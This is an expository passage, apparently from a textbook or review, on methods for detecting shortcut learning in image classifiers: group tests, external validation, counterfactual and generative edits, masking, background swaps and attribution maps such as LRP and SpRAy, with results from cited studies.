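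In a matched test, the evaluator pairs each cancer with a harmless lesion that has the same value of the shortcut signal, as Badgeley and colleagues did with hip fractures. Matching can also account for the cancers that looked harmless if the evaluator matches on lesion size, for example, as well as on the ruler. But matching on too much can remove a legitimate signal. If every cancer had a partner with an equally irregular border, a good model would score poorly because it could no longer use the border to tell them apart.

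Matching also discards data. Balancing the four groups at 50 photographs each would leave 200 of the original 1,000. Reweighting keeps them all and gives each photograph a weight:

weight = P(signal) × P(label) / P(signal and label together)

Half the photographs contain a ruler and half show cancer, so a photograph from a large group gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, about 0.56, and one from a small group gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. With these weights the ruler no longer predicts cancer, and the ruler-only rule scores 50%. The weighted score is less precise because it depends heavily on the 100 photographs in the small groups. It is only about as precise as an average over 360 unweighted photographs.

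If every photograph of a cancer in the collection included a ruler, there would be no cancer photographs without rulers to match or reweight. The evaluator would have to find some elsewhere or make them.

### Testing at another hospital

External validation can break correlations that nobody thought to record, which is its main advantage over a group test. But hospitals also differ in other ways, so the result is harder to interpret.

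Suppose a model uses only the lesion and finds 95% of large melanomas and 60% of small ones. At the clinic where it was trained, 80% of melanomas are large, so it finds 88% of all melanomas. At a screening clinic where only 30% are large, it finds 70.5%. The rate falls because the second clinic has a harder mix of cases, even though the model uses no shortcut. Different labels can also lower measured performance. If the first clinic took its diagnoses from biopsies and the second took them from a dermatologist's opinion, the second clinic would count a correct prediction as an error whenever the dermatologist was wrong.

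Conversely, a stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because both clinics may use rulers in the same way. External validation is most informative when the sites differ in equipment and habits, as they did in a study of pneumonia detectors across several hospitals.

To find out why a score fell, evaluators can reweight the second clinic's patients to match the first clinic's mix of large and small melanomas and check whether the drop disappears, or have one panel of doctors label a sample from both clinics. They can also train a new model on the second clinic's data. If that model does no better there than the original, the cases are probably harder or the labels less reliable. A better score is harder to interpret, because the new model may have learned a local shortcut of its own. The most direct way to test whether the original model relies on the ruler is a group test at the second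 clinic.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a thorough external test applies only to the model tested. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that retraining the same network on the same data can produce a model that has the same held-out score but behaves differently on other data, a problem they call underspecification.

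One of their examples doesn't involve a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this growth rate, not β and D separately. A rate of 0.2 per day could come from β = 0.3 with D = 10 or from β = 0.7 with D = 2. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. A forecaster couldn't tell the two apart by testing them on more early data.

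When lesions are hard to read, the ruler is the best predictor, and a retrained model will rely on it again. The problem is different if the lesion and the ruler predict equally well, because arbitrary details of training may then determine which one the model uses.

To measure how much such details matter, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting values. The researchers then tested each copy on held-out photographs and on artificially damaged versions of them.

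| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs hardly varied and gave almost no indication of which copies would do better on pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease, whose scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

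Unlike the pixelation test, another of their experiments tested a shortcut directly. They produced 100 versions of the language model BERT by training it from scratch five times and then adapting each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, every version's correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. They then used each version to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. A model that relies on gender stereotypes should rate professions with more women as closer to the sentence about a woman. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Versions with nearly equal standard scores thus relied on this signal to different degrees, depending partly on the random seed.

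A hospital that retrains its model every year has to repeat the checks each time, even if it changes nothing else. Likewise, someone who wants to claim that a training method avoids shortcuts should test models trained with several random seeds.

### Inferring the groups

A group test requires somebody to record the suspected signal. Some methods instead try to infer the groups from the errors of a deliberately weak or briefly trained model. In the ruler data, such a model might classify by the ruler alone. It would then misclassify the 50 cancers without a ruler and the 50 harmless lesions with one, so its errors would identify both small groups even if nobody had suspected the ruler. The evaluator could use the misclassified photographs to test a second, fully trained model.

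*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) points out that this works only if the first model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious signal. That is often a reasonable assumption, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. But if the first model relies on the lesions themselves, its errors will be on difficult lesions and mislabeled examples. The second model may do badly on those too, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence of a shortcut. Someone still has to inspect the errors to work out what they have in common. Some of these methods also need a small set of examples with known groups to choose their settings.

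Lin and colleagues tested the assumption on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, the digit's shape had a stable relation to the label and its colour was spurious. They swapped these roles in the other dataset. Colour was the stronger predictor in both training sets, but in the test data the spurious signal pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
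|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the groups from a first model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true sources of the data | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL effectively treats whatever the first model learned as the shortcut. This helps when colour is spurious, but when colour is the stable signal, EIIL discards it, relies on shape and performs far worse than guessing. IRM is designed to use signals whose relation to the label stays the same across sources, and it worked in both cases because the researchers supplied the source of each image.

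### Why the data alone cannot settle it

A better algorithm would not have rescued EIIL. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two different situations produce identical data. Put in terms of skin lesions, two clinics of equal size pool their records. In the pooled data, the lesion's appearance agrees with the diagnosis 75% of the time and the ruler agrees 85% of the time. Both agree in 63.75% of cases, only the appearance in 11.25%, only the ruler in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. There are at least two ways to explain these figures:

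| Explanation | Appearance agrees at clinic A, clinic B | Ruler agrees at clinic A, clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance is the stable signal | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| The ruler is the stable signal | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

If the two signals are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, both explanations give exactly the same pooled percentages. A model trained on the pooled photographs and labels therefore can't learn which explanation is right, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled data of this kind, another process with different stable signals would generate the same data.

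The proof concerns pooled data without a record of the source, but data from only one clinic is no better, because an evaluator sees just one relation between the ruler and the diagnosis and has nothing to compare it with.

In the example, recording which clinic each photograph came from would be enough to show that the ruler is a spurious signal. Lin and colleagues suggest that information that is easier to collect, such as the time or place of collection, may also be enough. But it has to divide the data into groups between which the spurious correlation differs. If both clinics used rulers in the same way, the ruler would look like a stable signal, and a model relying on it would also pass external validation.

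The other way to tell which signal is legitimate is to use knowledge from outside the data. A dermatologist knows that a ruler isn't part of the skin and can reject it as a signal without data from a second clinic. But if both signals were properties of the lesion, the dermatologist might not know which to trust.

### When the groups are tiny

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, and the smallest group in a real medical dataset may have fewer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied what happens when groups are this small. They built several datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 held out for validation, which they used to choose between models. In the more extreme versions, the suspected signal matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images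 and two validation images in each of the two groups where it didn't match.

One of these datasets, Camelyon17, contained microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The images came from two hospitals and were pink at one and more purple at the other. A network trained on them scored 99.0% on the validation images. On a test set with 1,700 images in each group, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

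With two images in a group, the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. The network got both validation images right in one small group and both wrong in the other. Testing by group would therefore have pointed to a problem, but could hardly have measured its size.

The shortage did more harm when Delzer and Bender compared methods for repairing such networks and used the group scores to choose settings. A model that is right half the time in both small groups has a one in 16 chance of getting all four images right, so a search through dozens of settings will probably find one that looks perfect by luck. Validation scores regularly overestimated test performance and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings. On another dataset of images, showing ovarian follicles, the researchers ran the repair methods once with the true groups and once with inferred groups. For one method, choosing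 a model by its validation scores on the inferred groups worked about as well as choosing at random.

Delzer and Bender inferred the groups with SpRAy, which clusters a model's attribution maps. It was almost perfect on synthetic squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. On photographs of smiling faces with a spurious watermark, it assigned 30 images to a group that should have had ten, and only 20% of those 30 had the right watermark label. In the tissue images, the clustering was disrupted by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures and happened to appear only in healthy tissue. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have found the same ones.

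## Changing the input and watching the prediction

A low score on cancers without a ruler may only mean that those cancers are harder to recognise. An evaluator can remove this ambiguity by adding a ruler to a photograph, or erasing one, and running the model on both versions. The lesion, patient and camera are the same in both, so any difference in the prediction must come from the edit.

### The effect of a signal

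Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a signal as

effect = average of [f(input with the signal) − f(input without it)], all else equal

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability it gives for cancer. If adding a ruler raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the effect is 0.8. A model that uses only the lesion gives the same probability with or without the ruler, so the effect is 0.

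Comparing different photographs can wrongly suggest that a model relies on the ruler. Suppose the lesion-only model scores every cancer 0.85 and every harmless lesion 0.15. In the clinic's data, 90% of the photographs with a ruler show cancer, compared with 10% of those without. The average score is therefore 0.78 with a ruler and 0.22 without, a difference of 0.56, even though the ruler has no effect on the model.

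Goyal and colleagues showed that a method can rate a feature as important even when changing that feature doesn't affect the prediction. They used a network that told horizontal bars from vertical ones. In its training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing only a bar's colour had no effect on the network's predictions. But TCAV, a method that looks for concepts in a network's representation, gave colour the highest possible importance score, 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were so strongly correlated in the data.

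The average effect of a change can be close to zero even when its effects on individual predictions are large. If a ruler raises the score by 0.4 in photographs from one clinic and lowers it by 0.4 in those from another, the effects can average to 0, so evaluators should also report the spread. Removing a signal can also give a different result from adding it. Suppose a model predicts cancer exactly when a photograph contains a ruler, a pen mark on the skin, or both. Erasing the ruler from a photograph that contains both doesn't change the prediction, but adding a ruler to a photograph with neither does.

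An evaluator who has the model can calculate f exactly for any image, but it is hard to make a second image that differs from the first only in the signal being tested.

### Hiding part of the image

If nobody knows which shortcut to look for, an evaluator can instead hide the region the model is supposed to use. *Mask of Truth* did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. The models had to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around a lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around a lung (effusion).

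The researchers trained separate models on five versions of the X-rays. They left one version complete, blacked out the lungs in two others, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and kept only the lungs or only the rectangle in the last two. Blacking out the rectangle is a stricter test, because blacking out the lungs along their outline still reveals their size and shape.

With the rectangle blacked out in both training and testing, the models still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every finding, with pneumonia the lowest. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the images contained more information than those three facts.

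This shows that a model could make predictions without the lungs, but not that ordinary models rely on the rest of the image. The researchers therefore took the models trained on complete X-rays and tested them on masked ones. For all five findings, these models did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. On the lung-only images, their performance on three of the findings was close to chance or below it.

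Some of the signals outside the lungs are legitimate. The heart lies outside the lung outline, and fluid around a lung may be visible just beyond it. To check how much a person could see, the researchers showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. He identified only two of 35 findings in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. He also had difficulty with complete X-rays, partly because he didn't know the direction of the beam, so the masks don't explain all of his misses.

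The same tests on photographs of the retina gave more reassuring results. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the models did best when the disc was visible.

| Visible part of the retina | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
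| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These figures don't suggest a shortcut, but the models could still have relied on the size of the disc, which does not indicate glaucoma on its own. Doctors look at how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup. The researchers tested whether the models used size by enlarging the masks only for images with one diagnosis. With the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUROC of the model that saw only the disc rose to 1.0, so it may have relied on the right part of the image but the wrong property. This test also has a flaw, because a larger mask reveals a ring of tissue around the disc, and the model may have responded to that.

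### When the mask affects the prediction

Black rectangles are also unusual in photographs, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed that blacking out pixels can push predictions towards unrelated classes. In one of its examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), ResNet-50 receives a picture of a flatworm with various squares removed. The network labels it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whether the missing squares were important, unimportant or chosen at random. An evaluator who saw only that the prediction had changed might conclude that the network relied on whatever was in those squares.

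Masked X-rays have the same problem. A model trained on complete images may do badly on isolated lungs, even if it normally uses the lungs, because its training images never showed them surrounded by black. Its success on images without lungs is stronger evidence that it uses other parts of the image, since an unfamiliar black area is unlikely to help it rank patients correctly.

One remedy is to train a model on masked images so that masking is no longer unusual input, but that produces a different model from the one under test. Another is to leave the region out. A vision transformer, a type of image network, divides a picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The evaluator can drop the tokens for the hidden patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduced the bias. However, the remaining tokens still carry their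 positions, so the shape of the gap may contain information that the model can use.

Evaluators can also repeat a test with different fillings for the hidden region. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, puts objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds as controls. If hiding a region has the same effect with all three fillings, the choice of filling probably didn't cause the effect.

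### Swapping the background

Replacing one natural background with another avoids large blank areas in the image. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted each onto the background of a different photograph. One of the networks they tested, a ResNet-50 trained on these nine classes, gave the following results.

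| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a black background | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one particular wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background with the object covered | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so the background alone is informative. The network also did worse with a misleading background than with none.

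Accuracy was 20.7 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the original photographs. Cutting and pasting caused part of this drop, because it leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by giving some objects a new background from the same class as the object. These images had the same faults but matching backgrounds, and accuracy on them fell by 6.4 points. That leaves 14.3 points for the mismatch between object and background.

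The same control would work for the ruler. An evaluator could paste a ruler into one copy of a photograph and a blank strip of the same size into another. If both raise the score equally, the model is responding to the pasted strip or to the skin it covers, and not to the ruler. (Edits to text leave no rough edges, though changing a word can alter the meaning of the whole sentence.)

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging backgrounds, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary background would cause this error.

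Covering an object can also leak information about it. The researchers hid each object by filling the rectangle around it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. A network trained only on objects against black should have learned nothing about backgrounds, yet it classified 23% of these images correctly, probably because the size of the filled rectangle revealed the size of the object. The researchers avoided software that learns to fill gaps from other photographs because it might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, restoring the signal they wanted to remove.

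### Letting a generator choose the edit

Masking and swapping require an evaluator to decide in advance what to change. A generator, a network that produces images, can instead search for changes that alter the prediction. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller version of a competition winner. (DeGrave had earlier worked on an audit of COVID-19 detectors that combined generated images with other checks.)

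The audit had five steps:

1. Train a generator for each classifier on each of two datasets, ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. The generator receives a photograph and a target score. Its training rewards it for producing a realistic image that gets this score from the classifier and from which it can approximately reconstruct the original.
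2. Use the generator to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to produce those two predictions or that contain visible faults.
4. Show the remaining pairs to two dermatologists without telling them which version is which. They say which looks more like melanoma and describe every difference they notice.
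5. Count how often each difference appears and which prediction it accompanies.

DeGrave and colleagues compared the two generated versions with each other, because any fault that the generator adds to every image should appear in both. An earlier version of the method judged realism by comparing generated images with real ones that the classifier had given the target score. If photographs with a high score happened to show less hair, the generator might remove hair merely to match them, even if hair had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues therefore compared generated images with real images of any score.

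After screening, 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images remained for each classifier. The dermatologists began by describing the pairs in their own words. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

The most common difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion. Darker lesions usually got more malignant predictions, which matches how dermatologists read them. Other legitimate signals included the number of colours in the lesion and, for some classifiers, an irregular pigment network.

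But the dermatologists also noticed changes in the skin around the lesion. Hair, brown spots and a pink tint all affected predictions, sometimes in opposite directions for different classifiers. In clinical photographs, the second most common difference was darker surrounding skin, which consistently went with malignant predictions. The competition-style classifier, which had trained only on images of light skin, showed this most often. Either skin tone or lighting could produce this change, so the generated images don't show which one the classifiers were responding to.

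These counts do not measure the size of an effect. A difference may appear often because it is easy to generate or easy for people to notice, and a barely visible change could affect a prediction more than an obvious one. To confirm one of the findings, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a simple formula instead of the generator. Pinker images got more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from the app Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

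This check makes the evidence on colour much stronger than the evidence on hair or skin texture, which the researchers could not reliably alter separately. The journal version of the audit is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

### Edits that change several things at once

Newer editing tools often use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images in many small steps. To edit a picture, the tool adds some noise to it and then removes the noise, guided by a written prompt. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to add diseases to chest X-rays and test whether adding one disease also raised a model's predictions for others.

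The researchers first had a radiologist and a radiology resident examine 400 edited X-rays each. The two readers judged about 93% of the images realistic, but they saw no genuine X-rays for comparison, so this figure may be too high. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two diseases from the main experiment.

Cooke and colleagues then added a single disease to X-rays that had no recorded findings, and gave the original and edited versions to four existing models. In all four, the edit changed the predictions for every other disease they tested. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the other predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles. The researchers concluded that all four models probably used unrelated diseases as shortcuts.

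However, the edits often added abnormalities that were not in the prompt. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to gain only fluid in the lungs (oedema), and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other diseases. The two conditions often occur together in real patients, but the editing tool also added enlarged hearts when the disease in the prompt gave no medical reason to expect one. Suppose 40% of the X-rays with added pneumonia also gain an enlarged heart. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would raise its score from 0 to 1 on those images, so adding pneumonia would appear to raise its average score by 0.4 even though it used no shortcut.

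The enlarged hearts could fully explain a higher heart score, but a higher hernia score is harder to justify medically. Even then, the experiment doesn't show whether the model responded to the requested disease or to the enlarged heart that came with it. The experiment also compared a real X-ray with a generated one, so traces of the editing process could have affected the scores. Passing the original through the same tool with a prompt for a normal chest would provide a fairer baseline, much like the matching backgrounds in the object experiment.

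Goyal and colleagues anticipated the general problem in 2019. A generator learns which signals occur together in its training data, so one trained on many images of bicycles beside cars may add a car when it is meant to add only a bicycle. The researchers recommended testing generators on simple images that can be edited exactly, so that the evaluator knows the true effect and can compare the estimate with it.

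For more complicated images, experts can label everything that changed, and the evaluator can keep only the pairs that differ in just the intended signal. The evaluator can also confine the edit to one area. *Mask of Truth* describes two diffusion methods for this. One automatically identifies the area to modify, and the other, RadEdit, lets the user mark which areas to change and which to protect. Neither method helps much with a signal that covers the whole image, such as colour balance.

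*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds the altered image from a causal explanation of the classifier's prediction, which distinguishes it from both generative tools and methods that copy regions from another image. Earlier work used such explanations only to interpret an edit after making it.

### Signals that nobody edits

A generator can reveal a signal that nobody suspected, but people still have to notice the change and describe it. In Bender and colleagues' study, a network could still distinguish photoacoustic scanners after most of the visible differences were gone. Two dermatologists comparing edited photographs could easily miss such a signal. Cooke and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their edits to X-rays may have made changes too subtle for human readers.

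DeGrave and colleagues calculated the average colour change in the pairs that the dermatologists had marked as differing in pinkness. An evaluator could measure changes in colour, sharpness, noise and brightness for every pair, including those with no reported difference. Attributes that scored high in an earlier audit of the data are good candidates for a direct edit, even if no generator has changed them.

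Rare signals are harder to find this way. DeGrave and colleagues note that their audit reveals little about features that seldom appear in the images, such as patches. A generator trained on images that include only a few rulers might never learn to draw one, even if the classifier being tested had learned from other photographs to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

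## Attribution maps and how far they can be trusted

An attribution map scores each pixel of a photograph by its estimated influence on the model's output. Evaluators usually display the scores as a heat map over the photograph. If a ruler stands out, the model may be relying on it, and evaluators can notice this without having to add or erase a ruler. But there are many ways to compute the scores, and some popular ones produce convincing heat maps that depend very little on the model.

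### Scoring the pixels

The simplest method takes the gradient of the model's output f, such as its score for cancer, with respect to each pixel value xᵢ:

score of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how quickly the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is different from how much of the output the pixel accounts for. For example, a model that computes f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ outputs 2.3 when x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 4. Of that output, x₁ supplies 0.3 and x₂ supplies 2, but the gradient is 3 for x₁ and only 0.5 for x₂.

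Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts with the output score and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance neuron j has already received. Suppose a cancer score of 10 comes from two neurons, 8 from the first and 2 from the second. The first got three quarters of its input from the ruler and the rest from the lesion, and the second got all of its input from the lesion. The ruler then receives 6 and the lesion 4, which add up to the original score. Practical versions modify the rule, partly because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which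 makes the fractions enormous.

LRP and the gradient can give quite different maps of the same model. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared them on a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, probably because moving the ball there would have changed the network's output most.

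Many other methods build on the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients sums it along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, so it highlights broad regions rather than individual pixels.

### The tag on the horse photographs

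Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns across an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They compared the two on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The models were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right photographs above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

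The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. In some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's maps instead highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

To check what the map suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edited pictures are only a few examples, but across the test set the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged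 ones, while the network did not.

### Clustering the maps with SpRAy

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps one by one, and a single map doesn't show whether a model uses the same signal elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps together:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class, such as horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, for example 20 by 20 squares.
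3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Divide the linked maps into clusters.
5. Look at examples from each cluster and decide whether what they have in common is a legitimate signal.
6. Edit some images to test any signal that looks suspicious.

The method estimates the number of clusters from a matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate clusters. Real clusters are rarely completely separate, so the evaluator looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

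For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four clusters. One showed horses with riders, and another showed hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The other two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The network's maps formed a single cluster, and so did the photographs themselves, so the four clusters came from the classifier's behaviour and not just from similarities between the pictures.

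The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so finding it showed only that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find unknown ones. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below each wide photograph by repeating its border pixels. In many aeroplane photographs this produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a cluster of maps that highlighted these strips, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand.

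They tested this by filling the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it only slightly. In photographs without aeroplanes, adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom of the image. The network could still recognise aeroplanes without the strips, so it also relied on other signals.

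Maps can also help to interpret a group test. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdle. The network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees. A jumping horse photographed from the front has a distinctive shape, which could explain why the network did well on these photographs without relying on the hurdle.

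SpRAy works best when the signals are in different places or produce very different maps. Delzer and Bender show this with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The maps of the zeros split into one cluster for colour and one for shape. But on their more realistic datasets, they had to draw most of the clusters by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the maps in two dimensions so that people can look for groups themselves.

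### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map is of little use for finding shortcuts if it would look the same for a different model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. In the first, the evaluator replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different. In the second, the evaluator trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that the labels no longer relate to the images.

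The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including the correlation between their pixel rankings. Some methods produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM as two such methods.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. It would outline both the ruler and the lesion in a photograph of skin, so evaluators could take such an image as evidence that the model uses whichever one they already expected.

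*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the weight test depends on the images used. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the object's outline may be both a reasonable map for a trained network and the easiest pattern to get from a random one. The researchers therefore made images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. On these images, both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test, because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

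A method that fails on one set of images may still work on others. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works, because its map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models on images with known spurious signals. The models estimated the age category of bones from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knees or identified dog breeds. In each training set, the researchers added either a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of a single class.

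They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding that signal to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class. They counted a model as normal if the switch happened less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

The researchers then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They used a similarity index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Maps from models that relied on the tag should resemble the ideal, and maps from normal models should not.

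| Method | Bone age, model relies on tag | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a large extent when the model didn't. For dogs, the ordinary gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal model than for the model with the shortcut. The similarity index may account for some of this resemblance, since two mostly blank maps will look alike. Even so, a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. With the blurred background, the methods did poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

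These results apply when the evaluator already suspects a signal and can find it in the image. Discovering an unsuspected signal is harder, because the evaluator may only have images without the tag, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps of a model that had learned the shortcut with those of a normal model on untagged images. For bone age, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods. The researchers conclude that no one would suspect the tag from looking at the maps. The lower figures mean that the two models' maps did differ, so they don't support this conclusion by themselves. But an evaluator with a single model has no normal copy to compare it with, and would not know that a difference came from a tag.

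A study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training images that most influenced a prediction.

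| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
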